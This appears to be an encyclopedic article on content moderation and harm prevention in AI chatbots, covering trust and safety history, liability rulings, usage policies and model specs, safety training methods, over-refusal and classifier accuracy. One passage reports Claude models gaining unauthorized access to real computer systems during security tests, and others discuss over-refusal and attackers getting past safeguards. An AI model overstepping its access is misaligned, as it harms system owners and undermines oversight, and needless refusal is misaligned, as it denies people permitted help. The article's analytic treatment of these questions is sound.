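# Content moderation and harm prevention in AI products, and how they relate to alignment

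## What is content moderation when the product writes the content?

Content moderation means deciding what text, images and video an online service will allow, and enforcing those decisions. It is one part of trust and safety, the company function that sets rules for a product's use, detects breaches and protects users from harm. Trust and safety teams first appeared at online marketplaces and spread to social networks, where users supplied the content. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then write new text in answer to a user's message. The companies behind chatbots and image generators also employ trust and safety teams, but much of the material those teams monitor comes from the company's own software.

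### How the work began

Moderation in early chat rooms and forums amounted to little more than an administrator deleting a comment or blocking a spammer. Almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from TSPA, the field's professional association. The auction site eBay was an early adopter of the name "trust and safety". According to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, "trust" meant users' trust in one another and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had wanted buyers and sellers to police one another, while Meg Whitman, who later ran the company, wanted a marketplace under central control. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, argues from company documents that trust and safety reconciled these aims by letting eBay control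 its users and present that control as protection. Other platforms adopted the model.

Content moderation grew with social media. In 2010 Dave Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook worked from a one-page checklist, manually deleting posts that celebrated Hitler or showed naked people. Willner's rules eventually grew to hundreds of pages. Thousands of moderators, most of them employed by outside vendors, enforced the rules, and Facebook added software filters. By 2024 Willner had also worked on trust and safety for OpenAI, and he judged that the whole effort "doesn't work very well", according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*

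In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what third parties post and leaves them free to moderate it. Over time, platforms added milder measures than deletion, such as warning labels, reduced visibility and blocks on particular features. All of these act on something a user has already written.

Trust and safety, the field that AI companies drew on, is in some trouble. By the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of trust and safety employees and thousands of contractors. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) describes recent firings and the removal of safety features, and concludes that the work is shrinking toward legal compliance and paperwork.

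### What changes when a model writes the reply

A social network decides whether to keep a finished post, but a chatbot company can shape a reply both in training and as the model produces it. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes this as a shift from asking whether something should stay up to asking "What should it say?" The second question has more possible answers. For example, a model can discuss a violent event without giving operational detail, or answer part of a request and decline the rest.

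The speed of replies limits this advantage. A reply appears within seconds, so no human moderator can read it first, and companies rely heavily on automated systems, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) observes. Most teams show the reply while the automated check is still running, the former Meta employee writes, betting that most replies are fine. Users may therefore see a bad reply that the company could have stopped by waiting.

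Some older moderation methods don't work in private conversations. On a social network, a misinformation filter could almost ignore the words of a post and look at how fast and in what pattern people reshared it. A conversation between one person and a chatbot has no reshares to track and no bystander to report it. Companies can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but they depend far more on the content itself, so software has to examine conversations people regard as confidential. OpenAI has argued that chats with AI deserve the kind of legal protection that covers talks with a doctor or lawyer, with an exception for automated monitoring. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of the exchanges.

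Harm can also build up over many messages. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, some exchanges run to hundreds of messages. Depending on the detection tool, 6.8 to 9.7 percent of the conversations contained toxic text from the user, and 3.0 to 5.8 percent contained it from the model, so what users write still needs moderation. But a toxicity score measures insults and threats, and a polite reply that encourages a dangerous plan would probably score low. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards become less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that violates its own rules. Warning signs can also appear in separate chats. For rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now uses short notes about earlier conversations, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in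 sensitive conversations* (2026) calls safety summaries.

Finally, the company may count as the speaker. Section 230 covers what users say, and a chatbot's reply fits that category badly. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) considers each possible speaker: the user asked for the text but did not write it, the developer built the model but did not produce the particular response, and the model is not a legal person. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that chatbot output looks "far more like authored speech" than neutral hosting. American courts have not settled the question. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that a federal court in California let a platform keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, but found that the protection might not extend to AI that revises or enhances advertising.

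A German court has gone further. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to subscription traps and fraud. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges treated the summary as Google's own statement and rejected the argument that readers could check the links. Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view. But days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court called such summaries a "new search result format" and found no liability, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. That case concerned trademarks and an apparently accurate summary, so the two rulings conflict less than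 they seem to. A conventional search engine in Germany becomes liable only after someone notifies it of a clear violation, but under the Munich reasoning a company would be liable for unlawful statements in its AI summaries even without notice.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer trains a model, the deployer offers a product built on it, and the user types the request. The developer and deployer are often the same company, and the roles overlap in other ways too. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* cites leading developers that also operate infrastructure, sell to consumers and use their own models for content moderation.

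How much each party controls depends on how the model reaches the user. When the model's developer runs a consumer app itself, it controls the training, the filters, the accounts and the user interface. It can close an account immediately, or retrain the model over a longer period.

Many products reach the model through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and display the answers. The developer still runs the model and can filter traffic or cut off access. The deployer decides what the product is for, knows more about its audience and can add its own protections. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) gives the example of Snapchat, which did this for its My AI chatbot. Anthropic builds this division into its constitution for Claude, which covers how the model should weigh Anthropic, the "operators" who build on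 its API, and end users. A deployer cannot assume that the API includes every protection in the developer's own app. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, as a measure for the company's first-party products.

The developer of a downloadable model, usually called an open-weight model, gives up most of its control on the day of release, because anyone can run a copy and alter it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two such models, warns that attackers could retrain them to stop refusing requests, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. In some cases, businesses that wanted the safeguards of OpenAI's own products would have to rebuild them. *AI Risk-Management Standards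 Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) extends the point to leaked models, since the developer cannot shut down what others build with them. An altered copy may also behave badly even if the original behaved well, a risk that *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) asks developers to document.

Safety work on these models therefore has to come early. Before release, OpenAI retrained the larger of its two models for dangerous biological and cyber tasks to see how far an attacker might get. A hosting site can still intervene after release, but blocking downloads doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. In 2022 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a far-right message board.

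### Four kinds of harm

A user can use the product to harm other people. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI says it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal obligation to alert anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Misuse more often involves scams, harassment or propaganda. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 trust and safety experts, who described attacks becoming larger and faster while requiring less skill.

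The product can also harm the person using it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son formed an intense relationship with one of its chatbots and died by suicide. Her lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. The case settled in early 2026. A system built to find and ban bad users does not address this kind of harm, because the user is the victim.

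False or outdated information can cause harm even when no one intends it. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, tested when Claude might give voters outdated information. The remedy was a banner that directed people to an authoritative source.

A model can also act badly on its own. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected to talk of models going "rogue", since they were pursuing the goal that people had set for them. But that September, Anthropic counted a fourth incident, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and judged the behavior misaligned. Masnick's point about the goal does not really rebut that judgment, because a person who breaks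 into a stranger's network to finish an assignment has also behaved badly.

Conduct of this sort is the main concern of alignment research, the work of making an AI system's own aims and conduct match what people intend. Governance is the set of laws, institutions and internal decision rules that bind companies and assign responsibility. The categories of harm overlap. The Florida litigation includes a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. If that is true, the case involves both misuse by the user and a failure in the model's conduct.

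### One message, start to finish

Suppose a ChatGPT user who has been writing angrily about a coworker asks a question about weapons. OpenAI's usage policy forbids using the product for threats or violence, and its model specification sets out how the model should behave. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse help with an attack but still answer neutral questions. A safety summary may supply a warning sign from an earlier chat. Automated tools, including safety classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, check the user's content and behavior for signs of a violation. A classifier may also block the model's reply. If the system flags the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and then dismisses it, escalates it or finds grounds for a ban. If OpenAI bans the user, it also tries to stop them from opening a new account. The user can appeal. If OpenAI sees an imminent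 and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

Most of these steps come from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which gives no figures for how many conversations reach each stage. Developers use several safeguards because any one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

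### Who does the work

Anthropic's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering because the work is too varied for one profession. The team writes the usage policy and tests it on difficult prompts with outside experts in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health. Classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, without costing too much or blocking harmless requests. Investigators trace patterns of abuse across accounts and follow hacker forums. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so they built new detection methods and a way to disable it for suspect accounts.

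The team also works with the staff who train Claude. ThroughLine, a company that specializes in online crisis support, advised on how Claude should respond when someone mentions self-harm. Anthropic passed the advice to its training team so that Claude would not simply refuse to talk. A Facebook moderator in 2010 had no comparable way to influence what people wrote.

People outside such teams do much of the least pleasant work. Filters learn from examples that people have to label. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had used an outsourcing firm in Kenya to label tens of thousands of pieces of text, some of which described child abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail. Automated moderation spares staff from reading every reply, but it still depends on low-paid contract workers reading some of the worst material.

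## How are the rules written and taught to the model?

Most chatbot companies keep two sets of rules. A usage policy covers what users and business customers may do with a product, and someone who breaks it can lose their account. A model specification describes how the model should behave, and staff use it to train and test the model. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers only the model, while usage policies, monitoring and enforcement cover the rest of the product.

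An incident can violate the usage policy, the model's specification, or both. If a user gets a chatbot to write a phishing email, the user violates the policy and the model departs from its specification. If a chatbot flatters a user into a ruinous investment, the user has done nothing wrong, so only the specification applies.

### Who writes the rules

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from teams including research, product, safety, policy and legal approve the final version. OpenAI usually aims to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its current models do, so the Spec is partly a target.

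OpenAI published a major rewrite of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions don't address. The rewrite also drops most rules about style, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He thinks OpenAI still relies on rules about how models should act, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on character and virtue.

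Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, partly in response to misuse it has seen. The current version, the *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on November 12. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already banned this, but the rules were spread across separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so Anthropic gathered them into one section.

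Google also separates the two kinds of rule. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to users, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list what the chatbot should avoid producing.

### Sex, self-harm and violence

The three companies agree on the worst material, such as sexual content involving children, and differ on some of the rest.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
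| Adult sexual content | Bans explicit content for all users, including erotic chat | Bans pornography; may make exceptions for education, documentary, science or art | Allowed erotica in appropriate contexts under its February 2025 Model Spec |
| Self-harm | Bans promoting or facilitating it, including requests for methods or ways to hide it | Bans facilitating it; Gemini should give no instructions | Trains ChatGPT to avoid facilitating it, calm the situation and point to help |
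| Violence | Bans incitement and facilitation, and glorifying graphic violence | Bans incitement; Gemini should avoid gratuitous gore, even in fiction | Trains ChatGPT to refuse tactics and planning but discuss violence factually |

The companies' rules differ most on sexual content. Anthropic bans explicit content under its universal standards, which apply to every user and use, so a company building a tool for romance novelists on Claude could not offer explicit scenes. OpenAI's February 2025 Spec reserved its strictest category for sexual content involving minors, which the model could not even translate or rework if a user supplied it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the Spec as placing erotica and gore in a milder "sensitive" category. OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, and a permissive rule for the model does not oblige the company to offer erotica in ChatGPT. The companies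 probably diverge here because people dispute whether erotica written for adults harms anyone, whereas nobody at these companies defends suicide instructions.

The self-harm bans are similar, but a usage policy is poorly suited to the problem. Anthropic lists "soliciting methods" as a violation, so a suicidal person who asks about methods may be breaking the rules. Help for that person comes from the model's training, which is meant to keep Claude talking with them.

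The rules on violence depend heavily on judgment. Google wants Gemini to avoid "gratuitous" violence but also to consider artistic, educational, documentary or scientific purposes. A war novel and a piece of torture fiction may contain the same injuries, and someone has to decide which scenes are gratuitous.

### How Anthropic decides what counts as harm

Anthropic's policy staff consider possible harms along five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy. For example, a chatbot that writes messages to people behind on a loan is unlikely to cause physical harm, but its messages could frighten people, cost them money, and pressure them into choices they would not otherwise make. In large numbers, the messages might also damage trust in lenders. The staff weigh how likely the misuse is and how many people it could affect. Anthropic's usage policy bans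 abusive debt collection.

Anthropic describes the framework as a way of looking at a problem, not a formal grading system. This leaves room for unusual cases, but two reviewers can therefore weigh the same harms differently, and outsiders have no score to check.

Anthropic stress-tests the model with outside experts and compares its replies with the policy. A bad reply suggests a problem with training or detection if it breaks a written rule, and a gap in the policy if it doesn't. Anthropic uses the findings to change its policy, training and detection.

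### What business customers can change

OpenAI gives every rule in the Model Spec a level of authority and trains the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. The company calls this the chain of command. Hard rules rank highest, and neither users nor deployers can override them. Most of them forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm (such as making a bomb), illegal conduct, or attempts to undermine the chain of command.

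Most other rules are defaults that users or deployers can change. For example, ChatGPT normally avoids abuse but can mock a user who asks for it. Tone and style can shift with the context, but the model should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when a user or deployer explicitly asks it to. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented this as letting users and deployers fully customize the model within fixed limits.

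Anthropic loosens some restrictions only for customers it has checked. Cybersecurity and life sciences customers can apply to verification programs that adjust the real-time safeguards. Anthropic can also negotiate different use restrictions with some government customers if it judges the remaining protections adequate.

Other provisions add duties for deployers. If a deployer uses Claude to give someone personal medical, legal or financial advice, a qualified person must review the advice first and have the authority to change it. The recipient must also know that AI helped produce it. Consumer chatbots built on Claude must disclose that they are AI.

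Some businesses need rules that no developer would think to write, such as how to discuss a competitor. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM, describes a standard file format for such rules. Each file lists what a reply may and may not contain, how the model should decline, and what the software should do after a violation. A lawyer can read the file, and a program can turn it into training data.

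### From a written rule to trained behavior

Suppose a company wants its model to help with legal business ventures without lecturing people. It must first make this rule precise. By OpenAI's test, a rule is precise enough if one reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would clearly see as following or breaking the rule. But Baracaldo and colleagues found that discussions among lawyers, managers and engineers easily produce policies too abstract to act on.

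Example conversations come next. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides the plan, and the bad reply insists on ethical questions first. OpenAI prefers examples close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, because easy cases teach little. Mowshowitz argues that many examples in the October 2026 Spec fail this standard because their considerations all support the same answer, so neither the model nor a reader learns what to do when considerations conflict.

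Training needs far more examples than a public document can hold. IBM's software generates them from the policy file, writing hostile or tricky prompts and replies that obey the rule. The researchers built it partly because existing datasets have too few examples on some topics. One public dataset had fewer than ten on child safety.

The chatbot first learns by imitating good replies. It then answers new prompts, and people or other models grade its answers against the rule. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict these grades. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. At this stage, Anthropic also has a model judge answers against the principles in the company's constitution. If Anthropic's safety staff find a recurring problem, they can work with the training team to update the reward model. They can also avoid retraining by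 changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives with each conversation.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with requests that clearly break the rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the replies, and people check the grading. To test for political bias, staff submit prompts from opposing viewpoints and compare how accurate and complete the answers are. For weapons and hacking, they measure how much the model would add to an attacker's abilities.

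None of this guarantees that the model follows the rule. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version, or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training set covers every situation users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently in a new setting. For example, a model that learned to refuse whenever the word "bomb" appeared would pass many tests but would also refuse a history student's question about bombs.

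Outside researchers have tried to measure how closely models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turned those rules into test prompts and used the developers' own models to judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, the researchers found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. The test is lenient in one respect, because a developer's model may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. OpenAI now publishes its own tests for the Model Spec and reports broad improvement over time, though it notes that judging older models by newer rules slightly exaggerates the trend.

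### Reasoning over the policy

In ordinary safety training, the model sees examples and has to infer the rule behind them. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI instead teaches the model the text of the rule and trains it to reason about that text before answering (Guan et al., *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024).

The researchers first gave a model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and had it work through the policy before replying. A second model, which also had the policy, selected the best results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these prompts and the selected results, so it had to learn the policy well enough to recall it without seeing it. In a further round of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy scored the final answers.

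Guan and colleagues found that deliberative alignment made models harder to jailbreak and also reduced over-refusal, two aims that usually conflict. In its September 2024 announcement of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, OpenAI reported safe replies to 93 percent of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71 percent for the older GPT-4o. o1-preview also answered 93 percent of harmless borderline prompts, up from 91 percent for GPT-4o. But o1-preview was also better at reasoning in general, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the safety training. By March 2026 OpenAI was describing deliberative alignment as helpful but incomplete. Some filters outside the model also work by reading a written policy.

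### Answering the safe part

Deliberative alignment still does not settle what the model should do once it has found a problem. Older training taught the model to either comply fully or refuse, based largely on what the user seemed to want. This works badly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker. A question about how a disease spreads, for instance, may have a useful general answer and a dangerous detailed one.

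OpenAI addressed this with safe completion, which Yuan and colleagues described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). During training, OpenAI scores each reply for helpfulness and safety, instead of trying to classify the user's intent, and multiplies the two scores to set the reward. A dangerous reply therefore gets almost no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model gets the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows, which may mean giving a general explanation or a safer alternative.

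OpenAI used safe completion in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, and also ran controlled experiments in which only the safety training differed. Safe completion made replies considerably more helpful. It also made them safer, especially on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the remaining failures were less severe. A patient attacker could still combine several individually safe answers into something harmful, which is a reason to look at whole conversations.

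OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach its models the five values in its October 2026 Spec. According to Constantin, the company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### One question about a dose, three people

Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The right answer depends on who is asking, and the model often doesn't have that information.

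An anonymous adult could be a cautious patient, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, or someone considering suicide. The model can sensibly give the maximum dose on the label, warn that exceeding it can cause serious harm, and urge anyone who may have taken too much to contact poison control or emergency services immediately. It should leave out detail that would mainly help someone plan an overdose. If the person has already mentioned wanting to die, the model should treat the question as a sign of danger and respond to the danger first.

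Anthropic exempts general medical information from its review requirement, but it treats recommending a dose for a particular person as high-risk advice. The requirement suits a company that advises patients better than it suits an adult asking a chatbot about their own tablets, where no professional is present to review the answer.

A nurse using a hospital product can reasonably expect a fuller answer, including toxic doses, symptoms to watch for and treatment. The hospital controls who can log in and can tell the model that its users are clinical staff, which is much better evidence than a stranger's claim to be a nurse. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to be more forthcoming about maximum doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors.

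If the nurse wants a recommended dose for a particular patient, a qualified person must review it, and the patient must know that AI was involved. The rules are stricter still if the model controls an infusion pump without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time, and the pump or a separate controller must enforce the dose limit independently of the model.

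If the model knows a user is 14, it should reply more protectively. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for extra care when a conversation with a teenager involves dangerous substances, self-harm or requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The model might give fewer dosage figures, check whether anyone has taken the medicine, and encourage the teenager to involve a trusted adult. It should still explain how to get urgent help, because a refusal could leave a frightened child who has overdosed without advice.

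### Refusing too much

Over-refusal happens when a model declines a request it should have answered, often because harmless and harmful requests share words. XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes questions about how to "kill" a computer process. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 model fully refused 38 percent of these prompts.

Refusal rates for ordinary requests have since fallen sharply. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45 percent fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. That May, the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on their safety tests, put each model's refusal rate for harmless requests below half a percent. At half a percent, a service that receives a billion harmless requests a day would still refuse five million of them.

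The rate also depends on which prompts the testers choose. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Most of those models predate safe completion, which is meant to weaken this link.

An average refusal rate can hide which users are refused most. People who work in medicine, security or abuse prevention ask alarming questions every day, so they are likely to be refused far more often than most users. Baracaldo and colleagues count over-refusal among the drawbacks of relying on a developer's built-in protections, and argue that each application should set its own policy for sensitive questions. A deployer can do that only where the developer lets deployers adjust the rule.

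### Speech rules without a mandate

A few unelected companies now decide what chatbots will say to more than a billion people. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, raised this concern in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024). They compared the usage policies of major chatbots with international human rights standards and found the rules on hate speech and misinformation too vague and broad. The chatbots also refused more than 40 percent of 140 prompts on controversial subjects.

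Those refusal figures are old, but some policy wording is still vague. Anthropic's current policy forbids "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity" but doesn't define the term. An accusation against a government agency can look like a conspiratorial narrative until someone proves it.

OpenAI mainly replies that it tries to leave most choices to users. It argues that if it trained models to follow instructions only when they matched its own idea of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore keeps the hard rules few and makes most of the rest adjustable. OpenAI also defends having detailed rules, because if the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse and the public would have nothing specific to dispute.

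The company also invites comments on the Spec. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and changed some of the Spec's wording as a result. Anthropic says it considers customer feedback in its yearly revisions, and Google encourages users to report bad answers.

These replies answer part of the objection. Published rules are easier to criticize than secret ones, and a company that trains a chatbot cannot avoid making choices about what it will say. But deciding which rules are fixed is a moral judgment, and many people never change a default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal, which could favor caution even where an answer would serve users better. OpenAI is free to ignore the views it gets from a survey of 1,000 people. Some government customers can negotiate different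 terms with Anthropic, while an ordinary user who dislikes a fixed rule can complain or switch to another chatbot.

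## How do automated filters catch what training misses?

Safety training leaves gaps. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, one of its downloadable models, on a standard set of requests for help with nonviolent crime, the model gave no unsafe replies. On a harder set of longer, more realistic conversations, about 31 percent of its replies in that category were unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI deliberately makes the second set difficult, so the 31 percent figure does not show how often the model fails in everyday use.

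Companies therefore add safety classifiers, which are separate from the chatbot's training. A classifier labels a message, reply or image as allowed or as a type of violation. It can check the user's message before the chatbot answers, the reply as it appears, or the whole conversation afterward.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95 percent, so it catches 95 of the 100. Its false-positive rate is 0.05 percent, so it also wrongly flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of the about 595 flagged exchanges are harmful, which gives the filter a precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, of about 16 percent.

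Nothing is wrong with this filter. Harmful exchanges are so rare that even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces more flags than the real cases do. If the filter stays the same and only the number of harmful exchanges changes, precision moves a great deal:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
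| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |

A good score in a laboratory test is therefore weak evidence of precision in use. The same filter would have a precision above 99.9 percent on a test set where half the items are harmful.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which content is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also produces more false flags. A company worried about biological weapons may accept wrongly blocking many questions to avoid missing one real case. Accepting the same share of false flags would be reckless if every flag closed an account.

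Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). A perfect filter scores 100, and the score drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. Because F1 includes precision, it also depends on how much of the test set is harmful.

### Learning from labeled examples

The oldest of the three main designs is a classifier that learns from examples. OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that other companies' software can call to check content, works this way. OpenAI's staff collect thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a fixed policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. These classifiers are fast, inexpensive to run and often accurate, but if the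 policy changes, staff have to relabel examples and train the classifier again.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a language model that takes a list of harm categories along with a piece of text and labels the text "safe" or "unsafe". Developers still compare newer filters against its successors.

One of those newer filters is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025 and trained on 1.19 million labeled samples. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes several steps meant to keep the classifier from learning misleading patterns. For example, the team paired harmful questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. People labeled only a small part of the data. Older Qwen models labeled the rest by vote, and their votes reached an F1 above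 90 against human labels.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content that some products would allow and others would not. To find such cases, the team trained a strict classifier and a permissive one, and marked the samples on which the two disagreed. A deployer can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it, which suits products that show text immediately, but this version is somewhat less accurate.

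The largest Qwen3Guard model averaged an F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests of user prompts, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. However, that average uses whichever of the model's two modes, strict or loose, did better on each test, and a deployer can't make that choice in advance for live traffic. With either mode fixed, the average falls to about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. The better mode also varies by test. On ToxicChat, strict mode scored 68.9 and loose mode 82.8, while on Aegis, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. The people who built these datasets disagreed about what counts as harmful, so a high score partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels.

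A deployer who adopts such a filter also adopts its maker's policy. Qwen3Guard's categories include "politically sensitive topics", which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions and historical events. A newspaper and a bank might want very different versions of that rule for their chatbots, or might not want the rule at all.

### Giving the filter the written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that classify content under whatever policy the deployer supplies. The model takes the policy and the content, which can be a user's message, a reply or a full chat, and returns a verdict along with its reasoning, which staff can read. A video game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, try it, and edit the wording the same afternoon.

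OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching human experts' verdicts. In OpenAI's main test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model's labels were right under all of them. Safety Reasoner got 52.2 percent of items right, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3 percent, the smaller one 43.6 percent, and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2 percent. The ordinary gpt-oss model of the larger size scored 32.5 percent, so the extra training helped.

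The differences are small on simpler public tests. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models reached an F1 of 82.9 on a 2022 moderation dataset, about three points above GPT-5. On ToxicChat they scored 79.3 and 79.9, below GPT-5's 81.0. The smaller model did as well as the larger one on both tests, which matters to a deployer paying for hardware.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total computing for the product. OpenAI tends to start a new product with strict policies and heavy checking, then relax them as it learns what the real risks are. It also runs some checks in the background,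 so it can still step in without making the user wait.

OpenAI did not train the models to keep their written reasoning accurate, and warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. This could mislead a moderator who relies on the reasoning to settle an appeal.

### Does the filter follow the policy it is given?

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that giving a model written rules does not settle how it will apply them. A rule that looks firm is one instruction among several, and the model's developer may have given others higher priority. Organizations are also tempted to skip testing because the rules are easy to edit, but nobody can tell from the wording alone how an edit will change the model's decisions. Neumann and colleagues focus mainly on online communities whose volunteers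 argue over their own rules, and they want models only to assist human moderators.

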